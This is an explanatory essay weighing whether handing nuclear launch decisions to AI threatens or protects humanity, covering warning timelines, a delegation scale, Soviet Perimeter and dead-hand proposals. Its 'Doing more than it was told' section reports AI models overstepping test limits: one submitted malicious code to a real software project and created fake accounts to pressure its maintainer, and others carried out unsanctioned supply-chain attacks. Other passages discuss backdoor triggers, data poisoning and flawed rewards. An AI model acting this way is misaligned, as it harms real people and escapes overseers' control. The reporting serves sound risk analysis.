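# Whether AI control of nuclear retaliation threatens human survival or protects it

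## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what handing it to AI would mean

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Specialists often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American version comprises some 250 separate systems by one estimate and will cost about $154 billion to sustain and modernise between 2025 and 2034. Computers are already used throughout it, and the dispute is over how much of the decision itself a state should hand to artificial intelligence.

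One camp fears that a machine would respond to a false alarm by starting a war nobody could stop. Another expects a guaranteed machine response to deter any attacker. A third hopes that AI would save humanity from its leaders' errors and folly. Few specialists defend full automation. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that there has been no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. A few strategists have argued for something close to that, so the claim is slightly too strong, but it is fair about the mainstream.

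The gravest version of the fear concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed several hundred million people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would be existential only if civilization collapsed and never recovered. The existential risk from nuclear war is the probability of such a war multiplied by the probability that it would end humanity or cripple it permanently. Handing the launch decision to AI would mostly affect the first probability, though a machine that chose how many missiles to fire would also affect the second. Human control carries its own risk, so the risk under AI control has to be compared with that.

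### Thirty minutes

A missile fired from Russian soil reaches the United States in under thirty minutes (Brown and Lewis, *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*). In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, set out what American officials would do in that time. His timeline starts when the Russian missile is launched.

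Within a minute, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust from the missile's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately passes its data to warning teams at the Pentagon, at NORAD (the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America) and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. If they answer medium or high, officers spend the next five minutes getting the president and any advisers they can reach onto a conference call. Around minute nine, the head of STRATCOM takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the options for responding and the likely civilian deaths in Russia, and recommends one option.

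Ground radars don't detect the missiles in mid-flight until between minutes ten and fifteen. The United States normally requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, before its warning system assesses an attack as real. On Blair's timings, the president gets the first briefing when only one of the two sources is available.

The president then has until about minute seventeen to decide. The advisers on the line mostly listen unless the president asks them something. The president has sole authority to order a launch, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that military advisers must transmit and carry out the order. The Pentagon war room checks the president's identity against a code and sends a launch order half the length of a tweet. By minute twenty-two the crews have authenticated the order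 and unlocked their weapons. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil between minutes twenty-seven and thirty.

American submarines start firing later, at about minute thirty-five, and each releases a missile every fifteen seconds. Brown and Lewis put the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, neither of which can be recalled in flight. Bombers need eight hours or more.

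Published estimates of how much of this half-hour the president would have to decide vary. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, and he told The Japan Times (2017) that a president could have ten at most. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three at best. The estimates differ mainly in how much time they allow for officers to assess the warning and crews to carry out the order. In Blair's timeline, the last ICBM leaves its silo at minute twenty-seven and the first warhead could land in the same minute, so a president who took five minutes longer would lose some of the missiles that a quick launch was meant to save. Under any of these estimates, there is no time to investigate a doubtful warning.

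All of this assumes an attack from Russian territory. A missile fired from a submarine off the American coast would travel a much shorter distance. If it took, say, twelve minutes to arrive, it would land while the president was still deliberating, according to Blair's schedule. Blair also expects stealthy cruise missiles from such submarines to escape detection for their whole flight, leaving no warning time. A strike of that kind on Washington could kill the president before any order went out, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a research institute, judges that getting a usable decision from a successor would then be very difficult.

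### Why anyone would launch on a warning

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles and before any of them has exploded. Silos do not move, so an adversary can aim at them, and a president who waits for proof of an attack may have fewer missiles left to answer with. The idea dates back at least to 1968, when a history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). The United States adopted the posture in 1979 and extended it to submarine missiles in the 1980s, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine. Launch on warning requires early detection, then a quick presidential decision, then a rapid launch by the commanders in the field, according to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020).

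The official term, "launch under attack", suggests more certainty than the sensors can provide. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out that no satellite or radar can tell whether an incoming warhead is armed, and estimates that the president has between zero and twenty minutes to decide. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that the option preserves the silo force in a war and so discourages anyone from attacking it. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead STRATCOM in 2025, took the same side in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), opposing any cut in ICBM alert levels. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, stresses that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information, at the risk of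 ending up in a worse position.

Missile submarines make that choice much easier. An enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find, so a state that keeps missiles at sea can retaliate even after absorbing a nuclear attack, which is called a second-strike capability. It can wait to see whether the warheads are real. Lin concludes that a country that gave up its silo missiles would reduce the danger from mistaken warnings, because it would have nothing it needed to fire quickly. So the seven minutes result partly from the forces a state has chosen to build, and the argument that only a machine can decide fast enough is weaker for a state that relies on submarines.

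Submarines solve only part of the problem, because their crews still need a launch order from someone who is alive to give it. Lin also warns that AI combined with better sensors might one day locate the submarines, which would bring back the pressure they now relieve.

### Five steps of delegation

"AI control of nuclear weapons" can mean anything from a better radar filter to a machine that starts wars on its own judgement. The arrangements fall on a scale of five steps:

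1. **Sorting.** AI filters and combines sensor data, and people judge what it means.
2. **Advice.** AI assesses the threat or recommends a response, and the leader chooses.
3. **Veto.** People order a launch, and AI can block it.
4. **Preset launch.** People fix the conditions in advance, and AI launches if it finds them met.
5. **Free decision.** AI decides for itself whether, when and at what to launch.

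On Blair's timeline, AI sorting would happen in the first fifteen minutes and AI advice would come during the STRATCOM briefing. An AI with only a veto could block the president's order before it reached the silo, so it could leave a real attack unanswered but could not start a war. Preset launch would remove the president's seven minutes of deliberation. People would still have made the decision, but months or years earlier, without knowing the facts of the case. Automated retaliation starts at this level. It means that once somebody has switched the system on, it can launch in response to a detected attack without a further human decision. The closest known system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter. A system free to decide for itself could also strike first or refuse to strike back.

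People who want AI for deterrence mostly want it to launch under preset conditions. Anyone who hopes it will restrain foolish leaders needs it to have a veto or to decide freely, because a system that follows preset conditions can't judge for itself whether a leader's decision is wrong.

The scale measures formal authority, but an AI system can have more influence than its formal authority suggests. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. Formally, the system only advises, and a human remains in the loop because no weapon fires until a person approves. But the leader would know only what the system reported about the attack, which would make the recommendation hard to refuse. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, would make refusal even harder.

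### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Preset launch can use a rule that a programmer writes by hand, without AI in the modern sense. For example, the system could launch if satellites and radars both report more than a hundred incoming missiles and headquarters has not answered for ten minutes. Anyone with access to the code can read such a rule and, at least in principle, trace how an input led to an output. The system will also follow the rule exactly in situations the programmer did not foresee.

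In machine learning, by contrast, developers show the system many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. This can capture patterns that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But Lin explains that a person who inspects the parameters generally cannot turn them back into rules or say why the system reached a particular conclusion. The system learns correlations, which are only as good as the examples. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers of nuclear warning systems have to use test flights, space launches and simulations. Lin considers AI safer for tasks where people can check its output against a known truth, and says they cannot do this for judgements of an adversary's intent.

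Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are learned models trained on enormous quantities of text, and they absorb its biases. They can summarise intelligence reports, compare options and argue for one of them, so they are best suited to the advice role on the scale. They are also the most likely candidates to make a free decision, since that would mean weighing politics and motives as well as radar tracks.

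Real systems can mix these types. If a learned model is used to confirm attacks, even a simple hand-written rule such as "launch if an attack is confirmed" is no easier to understand than the model.

### Missile defence and conventional missiles

Armed forces have already automated more of the decision to fire for non-nuclear weapons. Some ship and ground defences, including the American Aegis and Patriot systems, have preset launch modes, in which the computer fires at incoming threats by itself once an operator has switched the mode on. Commanders accept this because a missile may arrive within seconds, and because a mistake, though it can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, does not start a nuclear war.

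Senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is building, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, wants interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile while its engines still burn. By Blair's figures, the engines stop after four to seven minutes, and detection takes the first minute. The interceptor would have to fire at about the time the warning teams were first rating their confidence, probably before anyone had reached the president. That seems to leave too little time for a person to approve each shot with any care.

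AI used in conventional strikes can also raise the risk of nuclear war, even if it controls no nuclear weapons. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy's missile launches and preventing them by sabotage, cyber attack or bombing. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war. If the other side also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it might interpret their loss as the start of a nuclear attack.

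### Where known systems stand in late 2026

The public evidence, which is thin, shows AI being used in nuclear command only to sort information and give advice. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command, and the evidence published since then is mostly American.

Sorting is better documented. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what the machines detect. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Correll told the Senate that he favoured adding non-traditional sensors to the warning system, which would increase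 the flow of data. In September 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence. According to a Ukrainian account of the same project, *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (InternetUA, 2026), the system should merge radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and produce alerts with a confidence rating within five seconds, ideally two. Its intended uses range from helping an analyst to feeding automated command systems, so a sorting tool would be connected to something higher on the scale.

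Sources differ on how much AI is being used to advise nuclear decision-makers. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, says AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) finds that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing more on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continue. Both can be right, because NTI counts the systems that surround nuclear forces and shape what leaders believe in a crisis, and it names no AI that advises a president on a launch. General Anthony Cotton, while he led STRATCOM, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human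 decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. Several governments have also pledged to keep a human in the loop.

Some nuclear uses of AI play no part in the decision to launch. The US Air Force wants an AI interface to the maintenance data for its Minuteman III missiles, which is now spread across about sixty disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. An error there might ground a missile or leave a worn part in place, but it would not give a president a false warning of attack.

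## The case that automated retaliation is the gravest existential risk

Suppose two nuclear states have both switched on automated retaliation. The first state's warning network falsely reports an attack. The report meets the preset conditions, nobody has the authority to stop the system, and it launches. The second state's satellites detect those missiles within a minute, and its own system launches too. If silo missiles launch as quickly as in Blair's timeline, both land-based arsenals could be in flight within ten minutes of the false report, and the first warheads would land some twenty minutes later. Neither leader could recall the missiles, even if the two spoke by telephone before the warheads landed.

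Only the first event in that chain is a mistake. After that, the equipment works as designed, so a more accurate system on the second side would not help. Even without an automated system, a president who saw hundreds of real missiles coming would probably fire back. But automating the second side's response removes the chance that a person would hesitate, which matters most when the first launch is small. A leader facing four missiles might wait, or believe a frantic call from the other capital.

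The weapons for this catastrophe already exist. In many scenarios where AI ends humanity, a system far more intelligent than people must first find a way to acquire power, but an AI that controls nuclear launch has that power from the start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that even limited systems can be hard to control once somebody connects them to consequential decisions. A crude missile classifier connected to a nuclear arsenal would be one of the clearest possible examples.

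Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and weapons of mass destruction, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that AI control of nuclear weapons could leave everybody dead, partly because AI is brittle and easy to fool. James Johnson, a scholar of strategy, made a longer case in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on his warnings that AI trained partly on human data will carry the biases of states and designers into weapons, and that an adversary's AI could threaten nuclear command. But it also cites his point that AI might be less prone to the emotions and misperceptions that distort human decisions.

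Scharre and Depp (2024) took a more moderate position, arguing that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities as well as risks. They wanted nuclear states to commit to human control over the use of the weapons. Researchers who study AI risk in general tend to treat nuclear war as one danger among several. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call nuclear instability an underrepresented catastrophic risk from AI, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

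Most of these writers stop short of calling automated retaliation the gravest existential risk. Rendall and colleagues say the threat to human survival comes from losing control to AI far more intelligent than people, which they count as a separate danger from nuclear war. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list nuclear war among the catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover. The causal chain explains only how the war would start, so calling automated retaliation the gravest risk requires the further premise that the war would end civilization for good, most likely through nuclear winter.

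### Signals outside the training data

Developers normally test a machine-learning system on examples held back from training. A high score indicates how the system will perform on similar data, but the data in a nuclear crisis would be different. Bombers would disperse, radars would face jamming, satellites might drop out, and conventional missiles might already be flying. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that little data from nuclear crises exists. A system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one. She considers the gap between peacetime and crisis data a key obstacle to using AI safely here.

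A system can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Grey and Segerie describe an experiment in which researchers added noise, too faint for a person to notice, to a photograph of a panda. An image classifier labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The researchers designed the noise to fool the classifier, so the experiment is stronger evidence about deliberate deception than about accidental error. But it shows that a confidence score is a poor measure of reliability, and a preset rule to launch above some level of confidence would depend on that score.

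ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, notes that autonomy in weapons is generally most useful when time is short and communications are down. Those are also the conditions in which current models are most fragile, operators trust them too readily, and no human is there as a fail-safe. Automated retaliation is the extreme case because it is meant to work when the leaders are dead and communications have failed.

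### Real missiles, wrongly understood

The missiles that a warning system detects might be real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small drones, could do great damage without clearly crossing the line between conventional and nuclear war. The victim might eventually threaten or use force to stop the attacks, and the conflict could escalate. Autonomous weapons might also knock out command posts and nuclear weapons so quickly that the victim could no longer count on a second strike.

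Fear of losing its arsenal can also make a state quicker to launch. If AI-assisted intelligence could find hidden missiles and submarines, a state would have to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression of such a capability might be enough. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts the capability would ever be real, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent searcher. They answer that even an unfounded fear could make states quick to launch.

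A conventional exchange between automated missile batteries could look like a nuclear attack. Each battery detects a launch and fires at the launcher within seconds. Some of the missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and sensors cannot detect which is on board. After an hour, one side has lost a radar that also served its nuclear warning network, and dozens of ballistic missiles are heading for its territory. The usual cross-check between infrared and radar would not catch the mistaken conclusion that a nuclear attack has begun, because both would correctly show incoming missiles.

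People don't reliably catch mistakes at this speed either. Messmer recalls that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop.

### Breaking in

An attacker could plant the signal. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists several methods that would work on military AI: corrupting the training data, feeding the system false sensor readings during operations, or tampering with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a particular trigger appears. Grey and Segerie cite research in which poisoning 0.1 percent of a language model's training data was enough to create a reliable hidden trigger.

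A rival has little reason to provoke a launch against itself, but a third party that wanted two powers to destroy each other would have one. A rival might also provoke a launch by accident. If a preset rule counted silence from headquarters as a sign of attack, a rival that cut the headquarters' communications to gain an edge in a conventional war would meet part of the launch condition.

The difficulty of the break-in is changing quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). In April, it had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test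 in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The test simulated a company's network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An attacker on a launch network would have to get inside first, and armed forces try to keep such networks separate from the internet. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could reach an arsenal today, but better evidence about how long a defence remains effective. A nuclear command system has to last for decades, and it took only one new generation of models for this test network to go from never being beaten to being beaten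 in every attempt.

AI also helps people find and repair weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer and that attacks had not risen comparably. But Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attacks to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers.

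### Doing more than it was told

An AI system might exceed its instructions even if no intruder has tampered with it. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. No one was harmed, but in the worst case, AISI (2026) found, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

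In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the exercise in simulation to investigate the model's reasoning. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports a separate set of fully simulated tests, found such attacks more often in GPT-6 Astra than in two earlier OpenAI models.

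Neither the October investigation nor the December test involved a nuclear system. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal it had been given, though by means its testers had not allowed, which is a more ordinary failing than pursuing a goal of its own. Its bad reasoning is still relevant because developers could test a launch system only in simulations and exercises. A model that wrongly concluded it was in another exercise might launch real missiles because it thought they were simulated, or ignore a real attack for the same reason.

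Badly chosen goals could do similar damage. Suppose developers train a system by rewarding it for the number of missiles it launches before enemy warheads arrive. Launching early and treating doubtful warnings as real would both raise its score, so the flawed reward alone could make the system dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a machine can be dangerous without malice, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI will seek power or resist being switched off.

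### One point of failure

An error of any of these kinds leads to war only if nobody stops it. In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges of the research group Forethought examines what armed forces lose when they replace people with AI. Torges describes a military as a network through which orders flow downwards. Each level breaks its orders into smaller ones, so that "take and hold this island" becomes instructions to steer one ship or attack one target. This works because subordinates obey, but they keep a little independence. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit the facts on the ground, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it's plainly illegal. A corrupt order from the top therefore doesn't automatically reach the whole force.

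Automation removes that friction one layer at a time. A pilot who once led other pilots now directs a few drones, which carry out orders without objecting. Next, a lead drone directs the others, and the person moves up a level. In the extreme case, one person commands a force made entirely of machines, and a bad order reaches the weapons without passing through anyone else. Torges thinks the danger grows well before then, because it depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force. A foreign hacker could seize such a point, an insider could use it for a coup, and a misaligned AI might already occupy it.

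Torges writes about armed force in general and draws on nuclear command mainly for solutions, since nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in very few hands. The argument therefore fits some parts of nuclear retaliation better than others. An American president can already order a launch alone, and the officers below must pass the order on. Replacing launch crews, whose job is to carry out an authenticated order within minutes, would remove less independent judgement than replacing infantry. Replacing people earlier in the process would remove more than replacing launch crews, because warning teams can rate their confidence in an attack as "none" and the leader can decline to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's alarm in 1983, held a warning post.

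### Two machines and no referee

The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the standard model for how rival automated systems interact. Grey and Segerie note that some shares fell to one cent and recovered within minutes, and they imagine automated retaliation systems doing something similar "with missiles instead of stocks".

American market regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and then began trading them back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one fourteen-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases came to only about 200. Each program was following its instructions, and the trouble came from the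 loop in which one program's output was another's input.

Automated systems in rival nuclear states could keep raising each other's alert levels. One state's system detects missile launchers leaving their bases, classifies this as preparation for an attack, and moves its own launchers. The other state's system detects that movement and does the same. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre called this kind of escalation a "flash war".

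The market analogy understates the danger in one respect, because the market had protections that rival states lack. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of the worst trades. No higher authority could pause the systems of two nuclear powers, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

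In another respect, the comparison with the market crash probably overstates the danger. A feedback loop needs many small moves, but a retaliation system does nothing until its conditions are met and then makes one large one. Two such systems could face each other for decades without affecting each other at all. The crash is a good model of how alerts, jamming, cyber attacks and conventional fire might bring two states to the brink of nuclear war in minutes, but a rather poor model of the launch. Trading programs also interact all day, so their owners can learn from small accidents, whereas two retaliation systems would not really interact until the crisis itself.

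### Which links need a machine that can launch

Much of the chain can form before any state hands over launch authority. The table places each link on the five-step scale of delegation.

| Link | Where it first arises | What launch authority adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar or forged signals | Sorting | Nobody can discount the report before missiles leave |
| Misread conventional missiles | Before any nuclear delegation | The misreading becomes a launch |
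| Hacking | Any step, and in networks without AI | Deceiving one system is enough |
| Unintended conduct | Advice, through slanted recommendations | Under free decision, the system can act on its own bad plan |
| No person able to refuse | Preset launch | This link consists of launch authority |
| Automatic reply from the other side | Preset launch by the second state | This link consists of launch authority |

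The early links can do a lot of harm by themselves. The Arms Control Center, an American advocacy group, says that Petrov had one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. An officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, each requiring a response, and end up approving them by habit. An AI with only veto power would pose the opposite danger, since a hacker who took control of it could block a genuine order to retaliate.

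Keeping launch authority in human hands would therefore prevent an automatic launch, but most of the ways this chain of events could start would remain. Someone who fears it has reason to worry about the warning software the Pentagon is already seeking, as well as about a hypothetical doomsday machine.

### What engineering could fix

A defender of automation can reply that the catastrophe requires every step in a sequence to occur, and that engineers could prevent several of those steps. Torges sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three types. Codes and hardened communications ensure that a force obeys only genuine orders. Limits on how much of the force any one point can control prevent a single failure from compromising all of it. Requirements that a second party agree to an order, or that units refuse clearly illegal ones, guard against bad decisions by top leaders.

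Designers could make automated retaliation safer by limiting how many missiles the system controls, using a short hand-written rule instead of a learned model, leaving the system off in peacetime, and requiring two separately built systems to agree. A system that controlled ten missiles could not begin a full exchange by itself, though the enemy's response to those ten might.

They could also make the system wait for nuclear explosions on the country's own soil. A satellite fault can look like a missile launch, but it can't reproduce the flash, shock wave and radiation of warheads exploding in several places at once. Conventional missiles would not meet this condition either. A state with a secure second-strike capability could wait that long and still retaliate, and waiting would prevent most of the false signals described above from triggering a launch.

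Torges expects commanders to welcome those of these safeguards that protect their control and to resist those that constrain them, such as requiring a second party's consent. Limits on how much a system can launch also weaken the deterrent it is meant to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states racing each other to build powerful AI would give less priority to reducing risk. Each state can also build safeguards only into its own systems, not its rival's.

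Safeguards may also fail sooner than their builders expect. AISI spent five months on the network that the OpenAI models broke into, with help from a specialist security firm and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his team had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, but that anyone who claims the overall risk has fallen must also check the other paths and look for weaknesses that several barriers share. For example, two supposedly independent systems built on the same AI model could make the same mistake at the same time.

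The engineering reply is strong for a simple preset system that waits for explosions, although even that system could turn one terrorist bomb and a communications failure into a full retaliatory strike if its designers set the threshold too low. The reply is much weaker for a machine that decides freely. Engineers could limit how many missiles such a machine controls, but binding it to a rule about when to fire would remove the discretion it was built to have.

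## The case that automatic retaliation prevents war

Defenders of automatic retaliation worry most about a real attack that the warning system or the leader fails to recognise or answer. An attacker with a reasonable hope of killing the president, or cutting communications with the missile crews, before anyone orders retaliation has less reason to hold back. Defenders expect that a machine certain to retaliate would deter such an attack and so never have to fire.

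The best-known version of this case is "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'," an August 2019 article in War on the Rocks by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have taught nuclear command and deterrence to US Air Force officers. A dead hand is a system meant to secure retaliation after a country's leaders are dead or cut off, either by having a machine order the strike or by passing that authority to a surviving officer.

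### Attack-time compression

Lowther and McGiffin begin with shrinking warning times. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based and then submarine missiles cut that to minutes, and each time American engineers responded with new sensors and communications. Lowther and McGiffin doubt that engineers can keep up. They cite a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, could hit its target six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a ballistic missile and manoeuvre through the atmosphere, hiding their destination until the last few seconds. Ordinary cruise missiles fly low, follow the terrain and can arrive from several directions at once. One Russian firm sells a launcher for them disguised as a shipping container. An attacker might fire such weapons at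 the command network first.

The 2019 article proposes that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and send the order. This is preset launch on the five-step scale, but it leaves some judgement to the machine, which would have to assess what kind of attack was under way.

The argument conflates two problems that automation affects differently. A machine can help when satellites have seen a missile but the president has too little time to think about it. If no sensor has seen the missile, a computer can't respond any sooner than a person can, because both would have to wait for the explosions. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin described the hypersonic cruise missile as still in development and the stealthy one as already in service, so faster software would do less about the more immediate of the two threats.

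### What they proposed, and what they say they didn't

Reaction to the article was mostly hostile. In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had turned it into a straw man. He wrote that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four options they had offered. The other three were a stronger second-strike force, a policy of striking first if intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and putting American missiles close enough to Russia and China to shorten their warning time as well, in the hope of pushing them towards arms control.

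This correction is fair, since the original article did say that its main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever remedy the country chose. It also conceded that AI was "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn the board game Go. But Lowther did not withdraw the idea. He argued that critics demand perfection from AI while accepting human mistakes caused by stress and groupthink, and that the layers of safeguards that have contained human error so far could also contain a machine's errors.

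By 2024 the option had become a recommendation in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), which pointed to China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal, and described the system in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and, during a real attack, show the president the earlier choice that fitted best. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest choice and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary so.

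Much of the benefit comes from the manual mode. The president takes no part in nuclear exercises today, as Lowther and McGiffin point out, and would be deciding whether to retaliate for the first time with warheads in the air. Rehearsing that decision in peacetime seems sensible and doesn't require a machine that can launch.

The automatic mode is harder to defend, partly because it would look for the "closest" scenario even if the president had not considered the actual attack. A president might work through forty scenarios and then face a forty-first, such as a strike on two radar stations by missiles of uncertain origin. Lowther and McGiffin also want several algorithms of different design to check each function, with a person stepping in whenever the algorithms disagree. This guards well against false alarms and makes the design safer than its critics suggested, but it also makes retaliation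 less certain. The automatic mode is meant for cases in which nobody can be reached in time, yet in a disagreement the system would wait for a person who might be dead. An attacker who could confuse one of the algorithms might therefore escape retaliation.

### The officers in the bunker

Both articles cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter as a precedent. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russia's nuclear forces, gives the fullest account of how it fitted into Soviet procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). According to Podvig, the combat systems could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the top leaders would hold a conference call and could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that a launch order would travel through. Because this wasn't an order to fire, they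 could issue it while the evidence was still doubtful. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the leaders survived, they would decide whether to respond.

The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post the authority to launch if the leaders did not survive. The post could launch Perimeter's command missiles only if sensors detected the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions, and the post established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. These missiles carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and sent the launch order to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

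In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman writes that Soviet designers drew up a fully automatic retaliation system, reconsidered, and built one that left the final decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, quotes him describing the officers as "relatively junior", with no contact with the outside world and no way to recall the command rockets.

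Other accounts describe Perimeter differently. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviets, who detested the idea of giving officers launch authority in advance, built an apparatus that "automated retaliation". RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, but that description also fits a launch by three officers in a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin write that losing contact with the leadership would lead directly to launch, and mention neither the explosions nor the officers. Podvig says that outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators had, but that Soviet documents show officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, the leadership didn't support it, and the system never operated that way. His account is the best documented of these. If it is right, Perimeter was an indirect way of delegating launch authority to officers,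 which Blair says the Soviets detested.

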